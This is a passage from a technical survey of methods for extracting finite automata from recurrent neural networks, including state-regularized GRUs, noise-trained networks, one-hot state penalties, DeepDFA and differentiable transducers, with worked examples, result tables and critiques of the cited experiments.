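| Distance | exp(−distance / τ) | 0.40 (τ = 1) | 0.02 (τ = 0.1) |
| Dot product | exp(u · m_i / τ) | 0.57 (τ = 1) | 0.95 (τ = 0.1) |

With dot products, lowering the temperature sends the candidate to the centroid at 1, although it is closer to the one at 0, because a dot product favors long centroids. The dot product u·m_i equals half of |u|² + |m_i|² − |u − m_i|², and |u|² cancels in the softmax because it is the same for every centroid. The dot-product weights are therefore DOLCE's posterior probabilities with σ² = τ and priors proportional to exp(|m_i|² / 2τ). Unlike the effect of DOLCE's learned priors, this preference for long centroids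 does not fade as the temperature falls. If all the centroids have the same length, the preference disappears and lowering the temperature sends the candidate to the nearest one.

The bias does little harm to automaton extraction. The hidden state must land on one of finitely many points, but that point need not be the nearest, because the learned update can produce whatever candidate selects the intended centroid. The distance rule appears only in the preprint. The published conference paper and the 2022 journal version by Wang and colleagues give only the dot product, which all the experiments used.

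The effect of the temperature depends on the size of the centroids. If training multiplies every centroid by ten, the dot products grow tenfold, and the weights for a given candidate are the same as if the temperature had been divided by ten. The effect also depends on the number of units. Suppose a network has 100 units, every entry of one centroid is 0.25, every entry of another is −0.25, and the candidate equals the first centroid. The dot products are 6.25 and −6.25, so at temperature 1 the second centroid gets a weight of about 0.000004. This helps explain why Wang and Niepert could leave the temperature at 1, the standard softmax, without the gradual sharpening that DOLCE relies on. They started the centroids at random values between −0.5 and 0.5 and found that these settings worked well on all their datasets.

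A random draw has no gradient, so training with sampling would require methods such as REINFORCE, which runs the network with random choices and makes the choices that led to good results more probable. Wang and Niepert consider such methods less stable and less efficient, so they train with the weighted average.

The 2022 version adds two alternatives to the plain weighted average. One selects the centroid with the highest weight. Its formula makes a hard choice, which has no useful gradient, but the accompanying text describes a low-temperature softmax. The other, the Gumbel-softmax, adds a random number to each score before taking the softmax. The random numbers follow a distribution that makes picking the highest total equivalent to sampling from the original weights, so the softmax of the totals smoothly approximates sampling. The weighted average had lower test error than both on film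 reviews and handwritten digits, and it remained the default.

### Why the network becomes an automaton

Wang and Niepert prove two theorems about memory-less networks. The first is that, at any temperature, a network that samples its next centroid behaves exactly like a probabilistic finite automaton, a machine whose table gives the probability of each possible next state for each state and symbol.

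The proof starts from the fact that after a sampling step, the hidden state is exactly one of the centroids, say m_q. A memory-less network carries nothing else forward, so the next candidate depends only on m_q and the next symbol. The weights α depend only on the candidate and the centroids, which are fixed after training. Any two strings that bring the network to m_q therefore lead to the same transition probabilities for each next symbol. Evaluating the network once for each centroid and symbol gives the whole transition table.

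The proof fails for an LSTM because the cell state also affects the next candidate. Both the conference paper and the journal version restate the theorems for networks "without ∞-memory", whose hidden values stay within a fixed range. But the proof uses the preprint's condition that the network passes only its hidden state to the next step. A limited range is not enough, since a second vector with values between −1 and 1 could also carry information past the centroids.

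The theorem extends to networks with several layers if each layer has its own centroids. The automaton state is then a tuple with one centroid per layer, so two layers with 50 centroids each allow up to 2,500 states.

The second theorem is that a memory-less network becomes equivalent to a DFA as the temperature τ goes to zero, whether it samples or averages. The proof uses the fact that if a centroid's score is g below the highest, the ratio of its weight to the best centroid's weight is exp(−g/τ). With a gap of 0.4, as in the example above, the ratio is 0.67 at temperature 1, 0.018 at 0.1, and about 4 × 10^−18 at 0.01. In the limit the best centroid has weight 1 and the rest have weight 0, so sampling and averaging both give the best centroid. The rest of the proof is the same as for the first theorem, except that each pair of state and symbol now has a single next state.

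The proof assumes that one score is strictly the highest. If two centroids tie for the highest score, they keep equal weights at every temperature, and the average stays halfway between them. Exact ties should be rare in a trained network, but when scores nearly tie, the temperature must be very low before the average is close to a single centroid.

Neither theorem covers the combination used in the experiments, a weighted average at temperature 1. This average puts some weight on every centroid, so it lies between them, and the next update starts from a point that depends slightly on the path taken. The weight on centroids other than the most heavily weighted one is often called leakage, and it affects the two rules differently.

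A network with one unit and centroids at 0 and 1 shows the difference. Suppose that it should keep its state when it reads the symbol "a", and that its update for this symbol is u = 0.1 + 0.8h. From 0 the candidate is 0.1, and from 1 it is 0.9. With distance weights at temperature 1, sampling gives this table for the symbol "a":

| Current state | Probability that the next is 0 | Probability that the next is 1 |
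|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

This is a valid probabilistic automaton, as the first theorem guarantees, but it is useless for remembering a state. After ten symbols, it is in the wrong state with a probability of almost exactly one half. At temperature 0.1, the probability of a wrong move is only 0.0003 per symbol, but errors accumulate, and after 1,000 symbols the network is in the wrong state with a probability of 24%.

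Averaging at temperature 1 also fails here. A hidden state that starts at 0 moves to 0.31, then 0.42, then 0.47, and ends at the midpoint. At temperature 0.1, the hidden state moves to about 0.0003 and stays there for strings of any length, because each step cancels the drift from the step before. So an averaging network can keep its states apart indefinitely without reaching the limit, if the temperature is low enough for its weights.

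Wang and Niepert describe drift as the growth of hidden values on long strings and argue that their method keeps those values stable. Averaging does rule out unlimited growth, since an average of the centroids always lies within the region they span. But in the networks that Zeng and colleagues trained in 1993, the clusters drifted towards the middle and merged, and averaging prevents that only if the weights are sharp.

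### Reading the transition table

Extraction from a state-regularized network does not require k-means, since the centroids are already parameters of the network. What remains is to find out which centroid follows which. Wang and Niepert adapted their rule from earlier work on trained networks:

1. Feed the network a special start symbol and take the centroid with the highest weight as the start state.
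2. Run the network on the strings in a dataset. At each symbol, note the centroid with the highest weight, and add one to the count for the triple (previous centroid, symbol, new centroid).
3. For each centroid and symbol, keep the most frequent next centroid and discard the others.

The start symbol lets the network learn which centroid represents the start state. An end symbol triggers one more update without the pull towards the centroids, and the network classifies the result. The published algorithm returns only the transition function, but in a memory-less network the accepting states can be found in the same way, by feeding the end symbol to the network from each centroid and checking whether it accepts.

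The counting step comes from post-training quantization, and whether it is needed depends on how the network runs during extraction. Wang and Niepert write that they move the network to the most probable centroid at each step. If the hidden state is set to that centroid, a memory-less network always makes the same move from a given centroid on a given symbol. All counts for that pair of centroid and symbol then fall on one next centroid, so the majority rule is unnecessary. Evaluating the network once for each pair would give the same table without any data. With 50 centroids and two symbols, that takes 100 evaluations.

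If the network keeps its weighted average instead, and the algorithm only records the centroid with the highest weight, the same centroid and symbol can lead to different next centroids. The majority rule then hides these conflicts, as it does after k-means. The pseudocode tracks the index of the best centroid and does not show the hidden state being reset, so it is consistent with both readings. The counts are worth keeping in either case, because a centroid-symbol pair with two frequent successors is direct evidence that the network does not follow the table.

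Counting also gives an arbitrary successor for any pair of centroid and symbol that never occurs in the dataset, because every possible successor then has a count of zero. This is harmless if no string at all leads to that pair, but it produces a wrong transition if longer or rarer strings do. Evaluating every pair directly would avoid the problem.

In the journal version, Wang and colleagues add a second rule, which replaces the count with the average weight that the network gave to the chosen centroid. Suppose the network moves from centroid 3 to centroid 5 in 90 cases, with an average weight of 0.6, and to centroid 7 in 10 cases, with an average weight of 0.95. Counting selects centroid 5, but averaging selects centroid 7. A rare move with a high weight may be more informative about a sharp limit, but it may also come from unusual strings, and the paper does not compare the two rules.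 Extraction takes little enough computation that its inventors suggest running it during training and printing a DFA after every epoch.

### Results on the Tomita languages

Wang and Niepert used single-layer GRUs with 100 units. For each Tomita language, they first trained an ordinary GRU on strings of up to 22 symbols. If it reached 100% accuracy on the training set within an hour, they also trained a state-regularized GRU with 50 centroids, dot-product weights, averaging and a temperature of 1. The ordinary GRU met this condition for languages 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7. The state-regularized networks took about as long to train as the ordinary ones, and the extraction rule recovered the correct DFA for all five languages.

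The extracted automata were already minimal. The networks had 50 centroids available but used only as many as the smallest DFA has states. This is surprising because the training objective has no entropy cost or other term that penalizes extra centroids. Wang and Niepert call it remarkable and offer no explanation. The thresholded network of 1993, by contrast, used six hidden states for language 4, which needs four. The evidence for minimality is one reported outcome for each of five languages, none of which needs more than five states. A larger extracted automaton might well have duplicate states that minimization would remove.

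The weights for language 1 were also plotted at temperatures from 0.1 to 50, using ten centroids. Up to temperature 1, nearly all the weight was on one centroid at each step, and the network used the minimal set of states. The default temperature was therefore already close to the limit that the second theorem describes. The weight may concentrate less on one centroid when the language is not regular. On balanced brackets, which is not a regular language, an LSTM with five centroids gave the top centroid an average weight of only 0.83.

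For Language 2, the extracted automaton was correct even though only six of the 257 training strings belonged to the language. This is a good sign for the method, although the many rejected strings also carry information about where the language's boundary lies.

Wang and Niepert left languages 5 and 6 out of the main results because the ordinary GRU had not converged on them within the hour. In an appendix to the preprint, they report that they also tried the state-regularized GRU on these languages. It reached 97.2% accuracy on the training set and 96.8% on the validation set, but the extraction did not give a correct DFA for either language.

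Languages 5 and 6 both depend on counting every symbol. Changing any one symbol of a string in either language puts it outside that language, so a network gains little from tracking most of the string correctly, which may explain the slow training. But second-order recurrent networks with only four or five units learned language 5 in 1993, and Wang and Niepert suggest that two-layer GRUs might succeed where theirs failed. The base network and the time limit therefore probably caused the failure, which the centroids did not fix.

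Wang and Niepert tested only languages that an ordinary GRU had already learned perfectly, and for five of them the extracted DFA matched the known language. These results show that centroids can make a learnable solution easy to read, but not that they help a network find one. Wang and Niepert also did not test separately whether the network, which uses weighted averages of centroids, agrees with the extracted DFA on strings much longer than those it was trained on.

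## Noise and penalties that make the hidden state cluster by itself

Thresholds and centroids both add a step to the recurrent update that moves the hidden state to a chosen value. Another option is to leave the update almost unchanged and train the network in a way that favors clustered hidden states. Random noise inside the network makes loosely clustered states unreliable, and a penalty term increases the loss for them. Gradient descent still has to find the clusters, and it may fail.

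### Noise inside the activation function

Christian Oliva and Luis Lago-Fernández start from the simple recurrent network in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* and insert one extra term:

```
h_t = tanh( W_x·x_t + W_h·h_{t-1} + h_{t-1} ⊙ X + b )
```

W_x and W_h are weight matrices and b is a vector of learned biases. X is a vector of random numbers, drawn anew at every step from a normal distribution with mean 0. The noise level ν sets the spread and is 1 in most of the experiments. Since ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, each unit receives noise in proportion to its own previous activation.

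The effect of the noise depends on the slope of tanh, which is 1 − tanh²(z) when the weighted sum is z. The table shows how a random number of −1 or +1, a typical size at ν = 1, affects a unit whose previous activation was 1.

| Weighted sum z | Slope | Activation without noise | With noise of −1 | With noise of +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.76 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.96 |
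| 3 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.964 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.0002 | 0.9999 | 0.9993 | 0.99999 |

Near z = 0 the noise moves the activation across most of its range, so the next step receives a nearly random number. At z = 3 the same noise changes the activation very little. If the network's output depends on a unit, training can make that unit reliable only by driving its weighted sum far from zero, which saturates the unit, meaning its activation is close to −1 or +1. Increasing z beyond 3 makes the unit more reliable still, because the noise flips its sign about once in 740 steps at z = 3 but only about once in 3.5 million steps at z = 5.

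Without noise, training on short strings does little to correct slow drift in the hidden state. Noise displaces the state within a few symbols, so weights that cannot counteract the displacement cause errors that training can correct.

The loss also includes an L1 penalty, which is 0.0004 times the sum of the absolute values of all weights except the biases. This penalty pushes weights that contribute little towards zero, and the units they feed towards an activation of 0. Noise of a fixed size would do the most harm there, because an idle unit would output random values of typical size 0.6, and training would have to saturate the unit or remove all its outgoing connections.

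Multiplying the noise by the previous activation removes this conflict, because a unit at 0 receives no noise. A unit near 0 also tends to stay there. If it has no input or bias, each step multiplies its activation by a new random number, which at ν = 1 shrinks it to about 0.53 of its previous size on average. Units can therefore settle at −1, 0 or +1.

The method scales the noise at each step according to the activation one step earlier, so a unit that goes straight from 0 to 0.5 passes on the value 0.5 without noise. The method therefore does not strictly rule out intermediate values, although the researchers report none in their trained networks.

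### Clusters in the trained networks

The researchers trained networks with 20 units on nine regular languages: the seven Tomita languages, the strings with an even number of a's, and the strings that start with b and end with a (called BxA). They also trained networks to add two numbers in base 2 or base 4. These networks read one digit of each number at a time, starting with the least significant, and output one digit of the sum. In all tasks the strings formed a long stream with a separator symbol between them, and the network gave an answer after every symbol.

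The networks trained for 500 epochs, with gradients propagated back through 25 steps. In some tests, raising the noise gradually from zero worked better than keeping it constant. The networks reached 100% accuracy on the training and validation data for every problem, including Tomita languages 5 and 6, on which Wang and Niepert's GRUs had failed.

In the network trained on Tomita 3, only four of the 20 units were active, always close to −1 or +1. Four units allow 16 patterns, and eight occurred while the network read 100,000 validation symbols. Each symbol led from any given one of the eight clusters to a single next cluster, so the researchers could read off the transition table without choosing a grid or a value of K. Minimization reduced the eight states to the correct five. They report that extraction recovered the smallest DFA for every problem.

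The network for base-4 addition had six active units and 14 clusters, although the task only requires remembering whether there is a carry. The output layer receives only the hidden state, so the hidden state must also contain the current digit of the sum. Two base-4 digits and a carry add up to a total between 0 and 7, and each total gives a different combination of output digit and next carry. The smallest automaton that attaches its outputs to states therefore has eight states, so the 14 clusters must include duplicates. The weights were easier to interpret than the clusters because only one unit fed back into the recurrent layer, and it presumably stored the carry.

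Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Separation of Memory and Processing in Dual Recurrent Neural Networks*, removed this burden by placing an ordinary layer between the recurrent layer and the output. This layer also received the current input, so it could compute the digit. For base-10 addition, the noisy network without this layer had ten active units and an automaton too complex to print. (By the same count as above, even the smallest automaton would have 20 states and over 2,000 transitions.) The new network had two active recurrent units in every base they tried. So the size of the extracted automaton depends on what the hidden state has to do, as well as on what the task requires the network to remember.

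### Long strings and perturbed states

The researchers then tested whether the clusters were stable. For each problem they trained 20 networks on strings of at most 100 symbols and ran them on 100 strings of a million symbols. On Tomita 3 and BxA, the two problems they plotted, the noisy networks kept 100% accuracy at every position, whereas a standard LSTM began to fail after about 300,000 symbols on Tomita 3 and much earlier on BxA.

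These two languages are a narrow test. To classify a long BxA string, the network has to remember the first symbol and look at the latest one. For Tomita 3, a long random string almost certainly contains the forbidden pattern near its start, and after that the network only has to stay in its dead state. Both plots show that a network can hold one fact for a million steps, which the LSTM could not do. A language such as Tomita 5, in which every symbol changes the state, would test all the transitions over the same length. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the noise, because an LSTM differs from these networks in other ways and the plots include no version of the same network trained without noise.

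A second test started a network in one of its clusters, added Gaussian noise to the hidden state and fed it further symbols. In 1,000 trials on the Tomita 3 network, the hidden state returned to the centre of the expected cluster within about two steps, even when the noise had pushed some units outside the range from −1 to 1. The test was also run from every starting cluster with every string of five symbols, at noise levels of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The average distance from the cluster centres fell almost to zero in a few steps.

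The hidden state recovers because its units are saturated. Suppose a unit has a weighted sum of 4 and receives another unit's activation through a weight of 3. If noise lowers that activation by 0.2, the sum falls to 3.4 and the first unit's activation changes from 0.9993 to 0.9978. One step reduces an error of 0.2 to 0.0016, and the next reduces it to a few millionths. The two values of an active unit are 2 apart and the largest noise level was a tenth of that, so the test does not show how large a perturbation the clusters can survive.

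The researchers describe their results as "mainly qualitative". They show two networks in detail to illustrate what they saw in the rest, and do not report how many training runs failed to produce clean clusters.

### A penalty for undecided states

In *Learning minimal automata with recurrent neural networks*, Aichernig, König and colleagues (2024) added a penalty to the training loss to encourage the hidden states to cluster. They wanted to recover an automaton from records of a system's inputs and outputs. They used Mealy machines, which give an output with every transition. A DFA can be written as a Mealy machine whose outputs are "accept" and "reject".

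The network has an intermediate layer h and two softmax layers that read it:

```
h_t = a( W_hx·x_t + W_hs·s_{t-1} + b_h )
ŷ_t = softmax( W_y·h_t + b_y )        (predicted output)
ŝ_t = softmax( W_s·h_t + b_s )        (predicted state)
```

Here a is tanh or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The vector ŝ has k entries that add up to 1, one for each possible automaton state. During training, s_t equals ŝ_t. The network carries s forward and discards h, so s is its hidden state. The goal is to make s one-hot, with a 1 in one entry and 0 in the others.

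The loss for this purpose has two parts:

```
loss = cross_entropy(y, ŷ) + C · cross_entropy(hardmax(ŝ), ŝ)
```

Cross-entropy here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the target. In the first part, the target is the system's true output. In the second, it is the state that already has the highest probability, since hardmax puts a 1 at the largest entry and 0 elsewhere. The second part therefore equals −ln(largest entry of ŝ), which is 0.69 if the largest entry is 0.5, 0.11 if it is 0.9 and 0.01 if it is 0.99. Minimizing it pushes the largest entry towards 1 without specifying which state that should be.

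The factor C was 0.001 for the Tomita languages, so even a state spread evenly over five entries adds only about 0.0016 to the loss at that step. A large C could reinforce whichever state the network happens to favour early in training, when that choice is still arbitrary. With a small C, the network can leave some weight on the other entries and use it to store information, which is lost when hardmax rounds the state. *DeepDFA* (Umili and Capobianco, 2024) notes that discretizing a model only after training may fail, because the discretized model is not the one that training optimized. Its method pushes transition probabilities, rather than the hidden state, toward discrete values.

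Aichernig and colleagues deal with this by testing the rounded network during training. After every epoch they run it on all the training strings with s_t = hardmax(ŝ_t), and they stop training only when every output is correct. With hardmax, the hidden state is always one of k one-hot vectors, so the rounded network meets the condition for exact extraction. They then collect the transitions that occur on the training strings into a table. The table omits any pair of state and symbol that never occurs on those strings, although the network would compute a next state for it.

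The number of states need not be known in advance. The procedure first builds a tree with one node for every distinct prefix of the training strings and sets k to the number of nodes, which is always enough. It trains a network, extracts an automaton and minimizes it. It then trains again with k equal to the size of the minimized automaton, and repeats until the size stops falling. Each round allows up to ten training runs, because some fail.

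When the researchers set k to the correct number, the method recovered the correct automaton for all seven Tomita languages, from as few as 10 random strings for Tomita 1 and 500 for Tomita 3. These sample sizes are optimistic because the researchers enlarged each sample until the network produced the known answer, and they chose the activation function and number of layers separately for each language. Someone studying an unknown system couldn't do either in the same way.

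### What each pressure leaves undetermined

None of the three pressures fixes the number of states. The L1 penalty switches off units, and a noisy network with n active units has at most 2^n saturated patterns, but neither noise nor L1 discourages duplicates among them. The one-hot penalty limits the network to k states, but its formula does not favour using fewer of them once the network is trained. The penalty is close to zero whenever one entry dominates at each step, whether the network uses 5 entries or 50 over a whole string. Aichernig and colleagues argue that it does favour few states, because every additional state adds to the penalty. DOLCE's entropy penalty depends directly on how many centroids are in use.

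Even so, their networks used very few of the available states. The table gives the results of ten experiments per language, using random training strings, when the correct number of states was unknown.

| Tomita language | Average k at the start | Most states before minimization | States in the smallest automaton | Correct automaton found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 3 | 2 | 10 of 10 |
| 2 | 227 | 4 | 3 | 10 of 10 |
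| 3 | 740 | 13 | 5 | 10 of 10 |
| 4 | 135 | 6 | 4 | 8 of 10 |
| 5 | 135 | 5 | 4 | 10 of 10 |
| 6 | 70 | 5 | 3 | 10 of 10 |
| 7 | 135 | 6 | 5 | 8 of 10 |

In the four failures, the procedure did not confirm an automaton within its budget. It did worse on some of the data that an established learning algorithm had collected by querying the target automaton. On Tomita 5, it succeeded in one of ten experiments with 100 epochs per run and in eight with 200. The low state counts resemble the unexplained minimality of Wang and Niepert's networks and may result more from how gradient descent behaves than from the penalty. Training the same networks with C = 0 would help separate these two explanations, but the researchers varied only the number of layers and the activation function.

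Training with noise pushes the weighted sums to be large, while the L1 penalty pushes the weights that produce them to be small, so a stronger L1 penalty should give looser clusters at the same noise level. The activation of a tanh unit only approaches −1 and +1, so the clusters are small clouds. A later section gives the conditions under which a cloud can represent a single automaton state on every string. The one-hot penalty alone also leaves some spread, which hardmax removes, but hardmax changes the trained network.

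The **behaviour on unseen strings** still depends on the training data. Saturated units resist drift and hardmax rules it out, but, as with thresholds, the network may have learned a wrong automaton that fits every training string. Aichernig and colleagues ran experiments on three Bluetooth chips, one of which has a correct automaton with five states. For that chip, nine of ten experiments on the queried data ended with an incorrect automaton of six or seven states that reproduced every training record.

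These experiments accepted the first network in each round that fitted the data. When the researchers instead used all ten training runs in each round and kept the smallest automaton, seven of ten experiments found the correct one. Size alone is not a sufficient check, because for another chip, three experiments with random training data gave an automaton with the right number of states but wrong transitions. The researchers attribute these errors to gaps in the data and recommend testing the extracted automaton against the real system, as active learning algorithms do.

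## Building the network as a relaxed automaton

Noise and penalties act on a general-purpose network, so the transition table stays implicit in the weights until someone works it out. In a relaxed automaton the weights are the table. The network has one hidden unit for each automaton state, and its hidden state is a list of probabilities that add up to 1. Each input symbol has its own square matrix, in which the entry in row i and column j is the probability of moving from state i to state j. Reading a symbol multiplies the hidden state by that symbol's matrix:

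```
h_t = h_{t-1} · T[x_t]
probability of accepting = h_L · v
```

L is the length of the string, and v lists the probability that each state is accepting. The thresholded network of 1993 also had one weight matrix per symbol, but it needed a sigmoid to keep its hidden units between 0 and 1. In the relaxed automaton, every row of every matrix sums to 1, so the product is always another list of probabilities.

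Such a network is a probabilistic finite automaton, as is a state-regularized network that samples its centroids. However, it carries the whole distribution over states forward instead of sampling, so its hidden state can still take infinitely many values. Once every row is one-hot, the hidden state is one-hot too. If the entries of v are also 0 or 1, the network is a DFA.

### Parity as two matrices

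The strings with an even number of 1s need two states, "even" and "odd". In that order, the exact automaton is:

```
T[0] = | 1  0 |      T[1] = | 0  1 |      v = | 1 |
       | 0  1 |             | 1  0 |          | 0 |
```

Reading a 0 leaves the hidden state unchanged, and reading a 1 swaps its two entries. On the string 101, the hidden state goes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), stays there, and returns to (1, 0), so the network accepts with probability 1.

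Suppose training has reached only 0.9 and 0.1 where T[1] should have 1 and 0. After two 1s the hidden state is (0.82, 0.18), and after ten it is (0.55, 0.45). The probability of "even" after n 1s is (1 + (−0.8)^n)/2, which approaches 0.5 but always stays on the correct side of it. A network that accepts whenever this probability is above 0.5 would therefore classify every string correctly in exact arithmetic, although in 32-bit arithmetic the difference from 0.5 disappears after about eighty 1s. High accuracy alone is not evidence that the table is nearly discrete.

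The training loss is more sensitive. The cross-entropy on a string of ten 1s is 0.59 with the blurred matrix and 0 with the exact one, so long training strings push the entries of a parity network towards 0 and 1 without an extra penalty term. The same matrix products can also form the layers of a feedforward network, and *Symbolic Feedforward Networks for Probabilistic Finite Automata* (2025) reports that gradient descent can learn the probabilities in that form.

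### DeepDFA

Umili and Capobianco built DeepDFA on this scheme. Gradient descent would not keep the rows adding up to 1, so it adjusts unrestricted scores instead, θ for the transitions and φ for the accepting states, and the network computes its table from them:

```
T[x]_ij = exp(θ[x]_ij / τ) / Σ_m exp(θ[x]_im / τ)
v_i     = σ(φ_i / τ)
```

The temperature τ divides every score before the softmax or the sigmoid σ. The network always starts in its first state, and the loss is the cross-entropy between its acceptance probability and the string's label.

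The table shows a row with two possible next states, scored 2 and 0. The last column gives the rate at which the larger probability changes with its score. This rate multiplies the gradient.

| Temperature | Larger probability | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.035 |
| 0.1 | 0.999999998 | 0.00000002 |

At a temperature of 0.1 the row has practically settled on one next state, and the gradient is too small to reverse a wrong choice. Starting at a low temperature fails because it turns arbitrary initial scores into a fixed automaton. If the temperature stays at 1, the table may still be blurred when training ends, which makes rounding risky. DeepDFA therefore starts at 1 and multiplies the temperature by 0.999 after every epoch, with a floor of 0.00001.

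Training lasted at most 200 epochs, which lowers the temperature only to 0.82 on this schedule. Reaching the floor would take about 11,500 epochs. Umili and Capobianco observed that the relaxed network and its discrete version already had the same accuracy at temperatures around 0.8, so most of the sharpening must come from growing differences between the scores. After training, they read off the DFA by evaluating the scores at the floor temperature. In 32-bit arithmetic, this amounts to choosing the largest entry in each row, since a row becomes exact 0s and a single 1 whenever the best score leads by more than about 0.001. Hopcroft's algorithm, a fast version of the minimization procedure, then merges the duplicate states.

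A network trained all the way to temperature zero would be no different from its automaton. DeepDFA argues that this holds for its trained models, but its measurements show a gap at the temperatures used. For Tomita 3 with 100 available states, the relaxed networks classified 99.3% of the training strings correctly, while the DFAs read from them classified only 90.4% correctly. These DFAs still classified all 20 test strings correctly, so the test sets for some Tomita languages were too small to detect a wrong automaton. With ten available states, both the networks and the DFAs reached 100% on the training strings. Using the best of three network sizes for each language, DeepDFA recovered automata with perfect test accuracy and the correct number of states for all seven Tomita languages.

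### Learning random automata

A harder test used five randomly generated automata for each combination of 10, 20 or 30 states and two or three symbols. The training sets had 3,300 to 4,200 labelled strings of up to 30 symbols, or about 13,000 strings of up to 50 symbols for the largest automata. The 150 test strings were three times as long as the longest training strings. DeepDFA could use up to 100 states, or 200 when the target had 30.

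One competing method encodes the problem as a logical formula that can be satisfied only if some DFA of a given size agrees with every training label. A SAT solver, a program that searches for solutions to such formulas, then finds the smallest consistent DFA if it finishes. The other method applies the extraction procedure of Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav to whichever of several trained LSTMs and GRUs did best on a separate set of strings. Each table cell gives the test accuracy and the average number of states in the resulting DFA.

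| Target states, symbols | DeepDFA | SAT-based learner | Extraction from a trained network | DeepDFA, 1% of labels flipped | Extraction, 1% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2 | 100%, 8.0 | 100%, 7.8 | 99.9%, 16 | 93.6%, 11.5 | 98.4%, 132 |
| 10, 3 | 100%, 10.6 | 100%, 10.0 | 97.4%, 296 | 95.1%, 37.2 | 92.0%, 291 |
| 20, 2 | 100%, 14.0 | 100%, 14.0 | 99.9%, 197 | 99.6%, 14.7 | 98.9%, 359 |
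| 20, 3 | 99.9%, 18.7 | 100%, 18.4 | 69.5%, 390 | 96.0%, 34.9 | 66.2%, 420 |
| 30, 2 | 100%, 22.6 | out of memory | 99.9%, 77 | 99.6%, 22.6 | 98.2%, 239 |
| 30, 3 | 100%, 28.0 | out of memory | 61.7%, 373 | 98.7%, 55.1 | 60.4%, 339 |

The random automata contain redundant states, so the SAT-based learner's state counts are a better reference than the nominal sizes. DeepDFA's counts were within one state of the SAT-based learner's wherever the two could be compared. On the 20-state targets with three symbols, DeepDFA took 55 seconds and the SAT-based learner 857, though DeepDFA ran on a GPU and the SAT-based learner on a CPU. With 1% of the labels flipped, the SAT-based learner ran out of memory at every size. It has to fit every label, including the wrong ones, which may require a very large automaton. DeepDFA can leave a few labels unfitted, and on Tomita 5 it reached perfect test accuracy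 with up to 15% of the labels wrong.

The clean columns make DeepDFA look somewhat better than it is, because for the two methods that depend on random initialization they average only the best five of ten runs, while the noisy columns average all ten. For the smallest targets, all ten clean runs averaged 97.7%, so the flipped labels account for a fall of about four percentage points rather than the six the table suggests. Noise also increased the number of states in the automata whenever there were three symbols, from 28 to 55 in the last row.

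The extraction results are weak evidence of how faithfully extraction describes a network. On the larger three-symbol targets, the LSTMs and GRUs fitted almost all the training strings but only 60% to 70% of the longer strings used to select them. They had not learned the target automata, and the automata extracted from them were less accurate than the networks on the training strings as well. The comparison shows that with this much data a relaxed automaton is much better than an LSTM or a GRU at learning a random automaton. This is plausible, because the relaxed automaton can represent little else.

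The temperature may matter too. Grachev and colleagues proposed a similar network in 2017, with no mechanism for making its activations discrete. In these experiments it exceeded the two-hour limit on every random target except the smallest, where it reached 87%. Umili and Capobianco attribute this to vanishing gradients, which they say affect that network on automata with more than five states. They did not test DeepDFA with a fixed temperature, so other differences between the two designs could explain the result.

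### A transducer that learns from recorded actions

DeepDFA is trained with one label per string, which must be used to correct every transition. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, provide a target at every step. Their network controls an agent on an unbounded grid of cells, each blank or holding a symbol. At each step the agent reads the symbol in its cell, writes a symbol there, and then moves to a neighbouring cell or stops. A Mealy machine, a type of finite-state transducer, can control the agent by outputting a write and a move. The controller has a fixed number of states, but it can store intermediate results on the grid, so it can add numbers of any length by the method taught in school.

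For each task, the researchers wrote an expert transducer and recorded what it read, what it wrote and how it moved, but not its internal states. The network receives the symbols the expert read and learns to predict each write and move. It must learn on its own what to remember. The researchers recorded actions because Gold proved in 1967 that no method can identify every computable function from input and output pairs alone. Recorded actions remove that obstacle in principle, though the theory does not guarantee that gradient descent will succeed.

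The Softmax Differentiable Finite-State Transducer has three matrices for each symbol x:

```
h_t     = A[x_t] · h_{t-1}      (next state)
write_t = B[x_t] · h_{t-1}      (symbol to write)
move_t  = C[x_t] · h_{t-1}      (movement)
```

Column j of A[x] holds the probability of each next state when the current state is j, whereas DeepDFA puts these probabilities in a row. The columns of B[x] and C[x] hold the probabilities of each write and each move, respectively. A softmax over trainable scores produces every column and the starting distribution h_0. The agent carries out the most probable write and the most probable move. The update is multilinear, meaning that it is linear in each matrix and in the starting state separately, with no nonlinear function between steps. Matrix products can be grouped in any way, so training can multiply the matrices for different parts of a long trace in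 parallel. The first version of the model, in *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025), used the same update but allowed any numbers in the matrices, so its hidden state was not a set of probabilities.

### Sharpening and reading the table

Training begins with 100,000 updates on the recorded actions alone, using a squared error. The researchers then continue for 5,000 updates with a penalty on every column p of A, B and C and on the starting distribution:

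```
penalty(p) = 1 − Σ_i p_i²
```

The penalty on a distribution p is the probability that two independent draws from p give different results. It is 0.9 for ten equally likely outcomes, 0.18 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0 for a one-hot column. The total penalty is the penalty on h_0 plus the average column penalty for each of A, B and C. Its weight in the loss rises exponentially from 0.00001 to 100,000. The researchers call this annealing, although the softmax temperature stays at its usual value.

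Weighting this penalty too heavily at the start could make arbitrary choices permanent, as with the one-hot penalty of Aichernig and colleagues. This penalty acts on the table, including transitions that the training traces seldom use, whereas theirs acts on the states the network passes through while reading the training strings. After annealing, the largest entry in every column of the table was above 0.9999997.

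The researchers can then read the automaton without running the network on any data. For each state and symbol, they take the largest entry in the corresponding column of A as the next state, and the largest entries in B and C as the write and the move. They drop states that cannot be reached from the start and merge equivalent ones. Every remaining state has a learned transition for every symbol, whereas a table built by counting observed transitions may lack some.

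The final machines had 17 states for binary addition, 52 for binary multiplication and 28 for simulating Turing machines, compared with 11, 32 and 15 for the experts. Minimization doesn't close this gap because it accounts for every sequence of symbols, including many that can never occur on the grid, where the agent's own writes and moves determine what it reads next. Two machines can therefore behave identically on the grid but have minimal forms of different sizes. The next section examines the researchers' proof that the recovered machines are correct on inputs of any length.

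### Arithmetic and Turing machines

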